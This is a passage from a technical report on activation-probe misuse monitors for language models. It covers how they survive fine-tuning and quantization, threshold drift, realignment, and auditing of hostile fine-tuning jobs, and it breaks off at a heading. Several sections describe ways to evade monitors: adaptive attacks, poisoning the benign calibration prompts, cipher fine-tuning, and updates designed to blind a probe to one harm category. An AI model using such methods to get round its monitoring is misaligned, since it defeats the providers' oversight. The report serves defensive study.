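The monitor then averages the results over the reply, giving later tokens more weight. The similarity is 1 if h and w point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so someone who knows one key learns almost nothing about another.

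The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign exchanges. They tuned attacks against stand-in monitors because the attacker in this setting cannot use the real one. The secret-keyed monitor missed 37% of harmful replies on average, while an ordinary probe missed 93% and two text classifiers missed 79% and 85%. Attacks tuned against four keys at once rarely succeeded, and those that did showed no clear advantage against a monitor with a fifth key.

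These figures overstate the gain, because a sensible attacker would adapt to the monitor only if that worked better. The secret-keyed monitor missed 37% of harmful replies when the attacker tried to account for it, but 68% when the attacker used the same kind of attack and ignored the monitor.

| Monitor | Missed, attack ignores monitor | Missed, attack adapts to a stand-in | Attacker's better option |
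|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Secret-keyed monitor | 68% | 37% | 68% |

The secret-keyed monitor still does better, but it misses about two-thirds of harmful replies when the attacker picks the better option. On three other families of jailbreaks that were not adapted to the monitor, it missed between 34% and 67% of harmful replies. Aremu and colleagues suspect that some harmful replies produce only a weak signal under any key. If the altered model does not represent a reply as harmful, the key may have little to detect.

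The method also changes the model that customers use. Average scores fell by up to 2.2 percentage points on seven standard tests, with the largest drop in programming. Replacing a leaked key would require retraining the model, which is much more work than replacing a threshold or a probe.

The game also gives the attacker no feedback from the monitor. This fits a service that silently logs exchanges for later review, especially one that hosts an open-weight model, but not a service that blocks flagged replies, because each refusal reveals some information about the key. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor this way, so nobody yet knows how many refusals would make the key useless.

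## Does a monitor still work after the model is fine-tuned?

A provider may change a model many times after fitting a probe to it, by compressing the weights to save memory, training the model further, or letting a customer fine-tune a private version. Most people who make these changes aren't thinking about the monitor, so ordinary updates show how much damage it suffers when nobody is trying to cause any. Retraining the probe after every update requires labelled examples and testing, so a service with thousands of fine-tuned models may prefer to keep one frozen probe for all of them.

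A linear probe's score changes only if the activation moves along the probe's weights w. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so when fine-tuning changes a prompt's activation from h to h′, most of the movement is nearly at right angles to w and barely affects the score. A smaller change along w can therefore shift the score much more than a large change in other directions.

In the worst case, an update erases the difference between harmful and benign prompts in the model's activations, and no probe can recover it. More often, the difference seems to remain but point in a slightly different direction, so the old probe ranks prompts less accurately. An update can also shift or stretch all the scores, which preserves the ranking but leaves the threshold in the wrong place. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested for erasure by retraining probes on updated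 models in 42 cases. The new probes typically recovered 98% of the AUROC that the old ones had lost, so most of the signal was still there.

### How often the ranking suffers

Duan's main experiment used two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each linear probe used the last token of a prompt for one of four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, or distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

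Duan then applied twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The other seven used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices and adds them to the original weights. The LoRA updates trained for general instruction following, safer behaviour or the removal of personal information. The experiment had 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe copy.

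| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
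| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little harm, probably because it is meant to keep the model's computations the same. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) similarly found that quantizing Llama-3.1-8B changed the gap between activations for harmful and benign content by at most 4.4%.

The damage from fine-tuning depended on the monitor. Across all twelve updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. The harmfulness figure understates the risk from fine-tuning because a third of the harmfulness cells are quantization updates, and quantization caused only 16 drops of this size across all four monitors. For fine-tuning alone, the harmfulness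 rate must be between 50% and 54%.

These percentages are less precise than 2,520 cells suggests, because many of the cells are not independent. The merged and separate LoRA updates make the same change to the weights in two ways, and almost exactly the same cells failed under both. The five copies of each probe also shared most of their training data. The main comparison effectively covers eight fine-tunes of two fairly small models, so it shows that harmless fine-tuning can damage a probe but gives only a rough idea of how often.

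Fine-tuning may degrade probes that read replies more than probes that read prompts. In a smaller check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for reply probes and by 0.030 for prompt probes. A provider that monitors replies as the model writes them therefore can't assume that a test of prompt probes also covers its reply probes.

Duan also trained a predictor to estimate which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. It ranked failures better than a table of past averages when the kind of update was new, but only slightly better when the model was new. A provider could use it to decide which customers' models to test first, but would still need to test them all.

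### A large rotation can cost little

Measuring how far a model's internal representation has moved is a poor substitute for testing the probe. Suppose a probe fitted to the updated model would give harmful and benign prompts two bell-shaped distributions of scores, with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart. Its AUROC would be

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the two groups of activations form round clouds and the old probe points at an angle θ to the new direction, it keeps a share cos θ of the separation. At 30° that share is 87%, so an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to 0.90. At 60° the share is half, and the AUROC falls to 0.77.

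Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared four base models, which have learned only to predict text, with a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by training the base models on 800,000 examples. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

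In the reasoning models, probes trained before fine-tuning kept between 88% and 98% of the available separation, in every case more than the angle of rotation predicted. Part of the rotation was probably into directions that the probes do not read. Directions unrelated to safety rotated about as far, and the amount of rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

The result is encouraging, but Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan used the same set for the monitor that held up best. On prompts from another source, the base models' probes had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84, so a small change there means only that the probes stayed mediocre. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

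### The threshold can fail while the ranking holds

AUROC depends only on how scores rank against each other, so it stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones.

Now suppose that fine-tuning multiplies every score by 1.1 and then adds 1. A benign prompt reaches the threshold if its old score was at least (2.33 − 1) / 1.1 ≈ 1.21, which is true of about 11% of them. The order of the prompts stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. The table also includes a case in which scores shrink and fall.

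| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.1, add 1 | 11% | 96% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 0.9, subtract 1 | 0.01% | 24% | 0.983 |

A provider would soon notice the second case, because users would complain about refusals. The third case is more dangerous for a misuse monitor, because complaints would almost stop and the provider might take that as an improvement while the monitor missed three-quarters of harmful prompts.

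Shire and Kim (2026) found both kinds of failure in real models, as reported in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to updated models. They ran 18 tests on 16 published updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Selected results follow, with the false-positive rate after each update given as a multiple of the rate before it.

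| Update | False-positive rate | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | × 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
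| OLMo-2-7B, one later training stage | × 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% on average. The multiple is somewhat higher than these averages imply because Shire and Kim computed it separately for many random splits of the benign prompts. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. All these probes would still count as sound by Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

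The monitor became much too permissive only on the second version of Mistral's chat model, where its recall halved while its AUROC barely moved. An AUROC check can therefore miss this failure, though one example isn't enough to tell how common it is.

False-positive rates at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. In the second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the kind of update or establish that a finished chat model is safer to fine-tune. *The base case*, an anonymous October 2026 study summarised by Shire and Kim, found that rankings mostly survived while thresholds drifted. It found a similar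 difference between kinds of update, with thresholds moving less in models that already had some chat training than in base models.

The real models behaved much like the toy example. Shire and Kim estimated each change in the false-positive rate from only the new mean and spread of the benign scores. In the second group, the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90% of 63 tests, which covered several layers per model. Estimates from the mean alone were that close in 73% of tests, so both the shift and the stretch matter.

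A provider can use the same two numbers to check for drift without new labels. On the first group's updates, such a check flagged 92% of the probes whose false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the probes whose rate had doubled or halved.

### Training for safety can move the threshold most

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, on either ordinary instructions or data meant to make it safer. After 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer reached 21 times its target. The highest rate after training on ordinary instructions was 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not make the problem worse.

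The geometry helps explain this. At the layer the probe read, both kinds of training moved benign activations almost at right angles to w. But safety training moved them further, and the cosine between the movement and w was about 0.04, compared with roughly −0.001 for training on ordinary instructions. The activations therefore moved about 2.1 units along w under safety training and −0.04 under instruction training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training shifts ordinary prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so another run might give different results. Still, a customer who makes a model more cautious may disrupt its monitor more than one who teaches it to write advertisements.

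The median fall in AUROC was about 0.009 in these fine-tunes, much smaller than the 0.037 for Duan's LoRA updates. Shire and Kim don't explain the difference, but one likely factor is the choice of layers and tokens. Duan included six fixed layers and used only the last token, while Shire and Kim chose the best layer and averaged over many tokens. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 after some published updates. Probes that use a single token are also more sensitive to small disturbances such as typing errors, so probes that average over a prompt may hold up better after updates, though neither study tested this directly.

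### Re-setting the threshold

When only the threshold has moved, the provider can reset it using the same benign prompts as before. It runs them through the updated model and picks the score that flags 1% of them. In the toy example, the new threshold would be 2.33 × 1.1 + 1 ≈ 3.56, and recall would return to exactly 75%.

In Shire and Kim's first group, this procedure brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it does not necessarily restore recall. For the Mistral model whose false-positive rate had reached 15%, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the threshold was reset. Recall stayed lower because the update had slightly weakened the monitor's ranking, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

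A sample of 1,000 benign prompts also sets the threshold only roughly. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score in the sample, but the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7% because of random variation in the sample.

Because so few prompts determine the threshold, they all have to be benign. If ten of the 1,000 are harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold is above every benign score. Shire and Kim found that recall then fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Even five such prompts lowered recall by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine tests. The provider therefore has to control who can add to the collection. It could also have someone read the highest-scoring prompts before accepting a new threshold, which would take only a few minutes for a sample of this size.

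The prompts must also resemble the traffic the monitor will screen. *The base case* found that resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the benign inputs came from the population the provider had used to validate the threshold. This is a problem for fine-tuning services because a law firm's model, for example, will receive legal questions, while the provider's trusted prompts may be ordinary chats. The firm's own prompts would be more representative, but the provider would have to trust the firm not to include harmful ones.

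Using recent traffic to reset a monitor's threshold after a model update is risky, even if nobody tampers with the traffic. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of traffic scoring above the threshold constant across an update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% of traffic to 5%, the method treated the extra high scores as drift and raised the threshold. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 20% and 32%.

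### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

If an update has damaged the ranking as well, re-setting the threshold is not enough. One option is realignment, which keeps the old probe and converts the new model's activations into a form it can read. The provider runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and finds a matrix A that makes Ah′ as close as possible to h. The probe then computes

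score = w·(Ah′) + b

Duan tried realignment on a selected set of 216 cells, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. The test for success was lenient, requiring a repair only to regain half the lost AUROC or bring AUROC above 0.70, but the results were much better. Harmfulness probes had an AUROC of 0.951 before the updates and 0.954 to 0.958 after realignment. Personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and recovered almost completely. When Duan fitted the matrix to mismatched pairs of prompts, the probes did far worse than with no repair, so the gain came from a real correspondence between the two models.

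Shire and Kim's results are less favourable because they measured the false-positive rate. Their realigned probes also had good AUROCs, but the probes had lost little AUROC before realignment. With a general linear map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates and tests they examined. With a map that could only rotate or reflect activations, it missed by that much in 13 of the 27.

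One possible reason is that a map fitted by least squares tends to predict values closer to the average than the real ones. If realignment reproduced the ranking perfectly but shrank the spread of benign scores by 15%, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them would flag about 0.3%. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation had mixed results.

Duan's finding that realignment can restore a damaged ranking is compatible with Shire and Kim's finding that it does not reliably restore the operating point. A provider that realigns a probe should therefore set a new threshold afterwards. Duan's perfect repair rate may not hold elsewhere. *Fighting the drift*, another anonymous study that Shire and Kim summarise, followed probes through successive stages of chat training. Realignment often closed much of the gap between the old probe and a retrained one, but sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe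 unchanged.

To choose between the remedies, the provider needs some labelled harmful prompts. Benign prompts are enough to detect a change in the false-positive rate, but checking whether the monitor still scores harmful prompts higher than benign ones requires harmful prompts too. The provider can reuse the labelled examples from its original tests, since the update changes only the model.

### Making a probe portable, or replacing it

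Providers can also design the probe so that updates affect it less. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. The probe reads these angles instead of the activation itself. After an update, the provider runs the anchors through the new model once, without labelling anything. If the update only rotated all activations together, the angles would stay the same, and so would the probe's output.

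Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes kept their performance better than standard probes after model updates. Standard probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC, averaged over layers, after small LoRA fine-tunes. Anchored probes also worked to some extent on different models. On one safety dataset, their AUROC averaged 0.949 on the model each probe was trained on and 0.864 on other models. That loss is large for a misuse monitor, and the main results are AUROCs, which don't measure whether a threshold would carry over.

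With enough labels, a provider can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model, and it may be better than the original. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared probes on Qwen2.5 base models with probes on their chat versions at seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the error on the chat model was 60% to 87% of the error on the base model. In another model family, OLMo-3, the improvement was already present after the first stage of chat training. *The base case* found that probes trained on the base model withstand later training best, so a provider may have to choose between durability and current accuracy.

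### When fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's own refusals, even when the training data are harmless. The monitor then has to stop requests that the model used to refuse. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to prefer safe answers, then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. The success rate of two known jailbreak methods rose from an average of 5.8% before the fine-tuning to 50% after it.

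Blocking the replies that a probe flagged reduced the success rate to 4.2%, slightly below its original level. Refusals of safe requests rose only slightly, from 10.8% to 12.4%. A good monitor can therefore make up for much of the safety lost in ordinary fine-tuning, at least against attackers who do not adapt to it.

However, Guan and colleagues ran each finished conversation through a separate, unchanged Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probe to that model's activations, not the fine-tuned model's. The experiment therefore did not test whether a frozen probe would still work after the fine-tuning. It does suggest a way to avoid the problem, since a customer's training cannot change the activations of a model that the provider keeps fixed.

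The drawback is that the provider has to run a second model, in this case more than twice the size of the one it protects. With that much compute, a provider could run a text classifier instead, and Guan and colleagues found that blocking based on text classifiers also reduced attack success.

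## What can a provider promise when a fine-tuning customer is hostile?

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a monitor by accident, and a hostile customer can choose training data to weaken it deliberately or to get answers that the original model would refuse. The provider's main advantage is that the model stays on its servers, so the provider can intervene at every stage of a fine-tuning job.

| Stage | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
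|---|---|---|
| Submitting data | The examples, the starting model and settings such as the learning rate | The filter, its thresholds and the decision to train |
| Testing the tuned model | The model's behaviour, through the data | The test questions, the pass marks and the decision to release the model |
| Reading activations in use | The prompts and, through the data, the activations | The probe, its threshold and an unmodified copy of the original model |
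| Monitoring outputs | The prompts and sometimes the filter settings | The logs, the remaining filters and the customer's account |

### Screening the submitted data

Providers first run a content filter over the customer's examples. Microsoft's filter for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the filter finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI rejects files with too many examples that violate its usage policies, according to an error message a customer posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*.

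Some honest customers fail this check. The customer in that thread had already run the examples through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged none of them even at a threshold of 0.001. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that Microsoft's filter rejected for violent content, although the organisation needed those examples to train a classifier. Anyone building a misuse filter would need similar data.

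Hostile customers can get past a provider's checks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) collects eight attacks from earlier research that all evade basic content filters. More generally, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that no check that judges each training example or each exchange on its own can guarantee detection.

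Defenders therefore have to combine evidence from many examples. Suppose a feature appears in 50% of harmless examples and 55% of hostile ones. One example provides almost no evidence, but a hostile file of 1,000 would contain the feature about 550 times instead of 500, a difference of more than three standard deviations. But the provider has to know which feature to count, because if it tested 1,000 unrelated features, about one would be that far above its usual rate in an honest file by chance. Davies and colleagues add that training sets can be very large and that a customer's traffic can include many unrelated harmless exchanges.

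The file for a single job may also show only part of the data used to fine-tune a model. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model that an earlier job produced, so the provider needs to examine the data from every job that led to the model and compare the result with the original model, not just with the previous version.

### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model, using the same four categories as its data filter. These categories only loosely match what misuse monitors are meant to detect. OpenAI has no category specific to cyberattacks or weapons, though its "illicit" category covers instructions for illegal acts.

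Both companies tell the customer which categories failed, and Microsoft does not charge for a training run whose model fails. This is fair to honest customers, but it also gives hostile ones free feedback, so a provider should count repeated failures against an account. Microsoft's evaluation keeps only the final verdict, but a provider that wants to compare jobs later has to store more.

The test can also change without notice. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that the same dataset and settings that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued a fix. A claim that a model passed should therefore name the version of the test.

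The main weakness of a fixed test is that a tuned model can answer standard questions safely and still give harmful answers to the inputs its customer plans to use. Several of the hostile models Egler's team tested looked relatively safe on a standard set of 330 harmful requests, but gave harmful answers once the testers had used the training data to work out how to ask.

### Automated auditors

Egler and colleagues gave this work to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the training data, query the tuned and original models, run the standard test, adapt that test to what it found in the data, and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. With each set of tools, the team audited eight hostile and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times each. The table shows the share of audits of hostile models that raised an alarm.

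| What the auditor could use | Detected at 0% false positives | Detected at 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a test it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |
| Data and both models, with ten audits and a final reviewer | 49.4% | 50.7% | 0.843 |

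The set of tools with the best detection rate, 56.2%, had a fairly low AUROC and detected almost nothing when the team allowed no false alarms. Repeating the audit was more dependable. When a second-level auditor reviewed ten reports and could investigate further, detection without false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%.

The false-positive rates are much less certain than they look in the table. They come from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so a rate of 1% means a single flagged audit. Even if an auditor never flagged any of the five models, the provider could be 95% confident only that the auditor would flag fewer than about 45% of similar harmless models.

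The average detection rate also overstates how often the auditor would catch a well-informed hostile customer. With all tools, the auditor detected every attack at least once at the 1% setting, but it detected some much less often than others, and a well-informed attacker would choose one of the less-detected attacks. The team's attempts to distract the auditor failed, though they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

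Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One harmless fine-tune, on a language with little training data, made the model refuse less reliably. Egler's team notes that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak even a harmless model, so a provider can't define a false alarm until it decides how much weakening of the model's refusals it will accept. Newer models may make better auditors, and Egler's team also expects activation probes to help, since its auditing agent saw only text.

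*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a later audit method, offers more evidence about false alarms. It looks for models that someone has poisoned on a particular task. It shortlists the three most suspicious tasks and tests each one. The method flagged the same one of 30 clean models in each of three runs, and one or two of another 48. With one flag among 30 models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Most false alarms in the larger group came from one model that had learned to use the word "record" in almost every answer to one task, which is an ordinary effect of training. When the method tested every candidate task instead of a shortlist, it flagged most of the clean models.

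### Reading the tuned model's activations

A probe has an extra advantage over a text classifier when a customer has fine-tuned the model. Gao's point that an ideal text classifier could match a probe assumes a fixed model. If training has taught the model to interpret some text in a new way, the text alone may no longer be enough to tell what an exchange means, but the activations might be. The customer cannot alter a monitor on a separate, unmodified model, like the one Guan and colleagues tested, but that model has not learned what the customer taught the fine-tuned one.

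*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tests a linear probe on models that hostile fine-tuning had taught to answer harmful requests in disguised text. The probe reads Llama-3.1-70B's activations at layer 32, on the last token of the input. Youstra and colleagues trained this single probe on activations from eight versions of the model, each fine-tuned on a different dataset (four harmless, four hostile).

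The tests used new combinations of harmful requests and disguises. They included two new variants of attack families from the training set and one attack from a family outside it. The table compares the probe's detection rates with those of three other monitors.

| Monitor | Attacks in the training set | Two new variants | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% and 99.3% | 99.5% |
| The tuned model, judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% | 99.7% and 88.5% | 99.7% |
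| An unmodified Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 100% and 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0% and 0.2% | 0% |

Both general-purpose language models slightly beat the probe on two of the three new attacks, helped by explicit instructions to look for disguised text. But each did much worse on some other attack, while the probe never fell below 96.8%. The probe needed varied training data, because a version trained only on plain text generalised poorly to disguised requests. Adding one family of attacks to the training data improved it dramatically. A provider that wants similar results has to attack its own models and train its probe on the attacks it finds.

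The result for unseen attacks is encouraging but covers only one new family. The test also left out harmless requests to the hostile models, so the probe could have scored well partly by recognising an unusual fine-tune or unusual text, much as Fomin's probes could have relied on recognising a dataset. Such a probe might still help a provider find hostile models, but it would cause false alarms for customers with an honest reason to train on unusual text.

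The probe was 99.6% to 100% accurate on the harmless fine-tunes. Those tests mixed ordinary prompts with openly harmful ones, so accuracy alone doesn't give the false-positive rate. If half the prompts were harmless and all the errors were false positives, 99.6% accuracy would mean a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The paper describes the probe's false-positive rates as "low to moderate".

Youstra's team also tested whether harmfulness lies along a single direction in the activations. They fitted a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this for 500 rounds. The first 100 probes separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly, and later ones did better than chance until about the 300th. The team warns that a single probe may miss harm that appears in other directions. A provider could therefore run several probes that use different directions, so that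 a change along one direction would not disable the whole monitor.

The team did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. They also did not test the kind of attack behind Davies and colleagues' result, so it is still unknown whether reading activations overcomes the limit on judging samples one at a time.

### When an update targets the monitor

An attacker can also design an update to target the probe itself. Shire and Kim tested whether such an update could weaken a frozen probe for one category of harm without setting off either the AUROC check or their drift check on benign prompts.

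The experiment used 30 altered versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each aimed at one of three categories. An attack counted as a success if recall in its category fell by at least 10 percentage points even after the provider reset the threshold, neither check raised an alert, and the model otherwise behaved normally. At the stronger of two settings, the attack succeeded in three of five runs for one category and two of five for another. In the second category, a third run failed only because the model's score on a general science test was slightly too low.

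A check of overall recall and a check that uses only benign prompts could both miss fine-tuning that lowers the monitor's recall on one category of harmful prompts. If that category makes up a tenth of the harmful test prompts and its recall falls from 80% to 50%, overall recall falls by only three points. The scores of benign prompts need not change at all.

Shire and Kim did catch the attacks with labelled harmful prompts that the provider had kept back, 47 to 99 for each category. They measured recall on each category before and after the update and raised an alarm if recall on any category fell too far. This check flagged all eight of the stronger attacks that had cut recall as defined above, including the three that had evaded the other checks in the first category. It raised no false alarms in 603 comparisons with clean updates, but Shire and Kim had set the alarm level to ensure that.

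Such small prompt sets measure the damage only roughly. With 47 prompts, a fall of ten percentage points reflects a change on only about five prompts. The estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases. Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it. The check covers only the categories in its prompts, and it works only while those prompts stay secret.

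The experiment also let the attacker control the update's weights. A customer who can only submit examples might not be able to do the same damage. Still, the test needs so few prompts that a provider has little reason to skip it.

### Outputs and the customer's record

Once the model is in use, the provider can still filter its replies, keep logs and suspend the account, but some of these controls may be weaker than they appear. Ayala's organisation had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, so a provider's promise has to depend on monitors that the customer can't change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* reserve the company's right to monitor use and customer content but state that it has no obligation to do so. Customers and regulators therefore can't rely on this monitoring.

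A provider can use a customer's record to identify a hostile model even if the monitor misses some harmful exchanges. Suppose a probe catches 96.8% of harmful exchanges, its worst result in Youstra's tests, and the provider suspends the model at the first confirmed flag. If misses were independent, only about one hostile model in 31 would produce an undetected harmful answer before suspension. But if the customer had trained the model so that the probe missed a whole category of harmful exchanges, the misses would not be independent and the customer might never trigger a flag. This is another reason to test each category before release.

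After a confirmed flag, the provider can re-examine the customer's earlier jobs and look for similar data in other accounts. It can do this only if it has kept the training files, the audit reports and enough of the traffic.

Some providers now offer fine-tuning mainly to customers they already know. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers. Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows developers how to tune the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. A provider has more history to examine for existing customers, but this does not protect against someone who takes over a trusted account.

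### What the provider can promise

The evidence supports a promise about a particular tuned model and a list of known attack methods:

*On this tuned model, at a stated false-positive rate, the monitor catches at least a stated share of harmful exchanges in each tested category, when the customer uses the attack methods that the provider has tested.*

The provider can make this promise only if it keeps the weights and runs monitors that the customer cannot switch off. It has to test the finished model with secret labelled prompts in every category the promise covers, and set the threshold on trusted benign prompts that resemble the customer's traffic. It also has to measure the detection rate on attacks against similar models. If the promise covers new attack families, those tests have to include whole families that were left out of the probe's training. After any further training or change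 to the monitor, the promise no longer holds until the provider repeats the tests.

Auditing the data and the customer's record makes a hostile job more likely to fail, but the audits' detection rate is hard to combine with the probe's because Egler's 56.2% is a share of audits, while Youstra's 96.8% is a share of exchanges with models already in use. A customer may also find a method that defeats both the audits and the probe. If a harm is too serious to rely on a list of known attack methods, the provider can refuse to offer fine-tuning on models capable of causing it.

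## What is left once someone holds the weights?

A provider can keep its promises about detection only while it runs the model. A monitor is a separate program, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run the monitor too, so even a probe with perfect recall can't guarantee detection on a private copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external safeguards of this kind "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

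Some developers publish monitors alongside their open models anyway, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, and companies can build these into their products. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that removable safeguards can also prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open release, finds such safeguards worthwhile when the opportunistic misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause for people doing defensive work. Their value therefore depends on how many people leave them in place, and they offer no protection against anyone who removes them.

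### Released, stolen and hosted weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper's team wrote. The developer of an open model also has no logs of how people use their copies, so it cannot find successful attacks and respond to them.

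A thief has the same control over a stolen copy, but other users may still have to go through the monitored service. The developer's claims about those users can remain true if the thief keeps the weights private. The thief has little reason to attack the service, but could use the copy to prepare attack prompts for people who don't have one. If the developer stored the probe on the same servers, the thief may have that too. A stolen closed model may also be more dangerous than an open one, because a developer that relies on monitors has less reason to remove dangerous knowledge.

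In the third case, a company hosts a model whose weights are public. The company runs the monitor, so it can still make a claim about detecting misuse on its own service. That claim matters less than it would for a closed model, because an attacker with enough hardware can run the public copy without a monitor. The monitor matters most when the attacker can't afford that hardware, or when the hosted version has something the public copy lacks, such as private fine-tuning or access to tools.

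A developer could also release only part of a model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, where a probe could still read their activations. But Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes with larger ones.

### What a host can still keep secret

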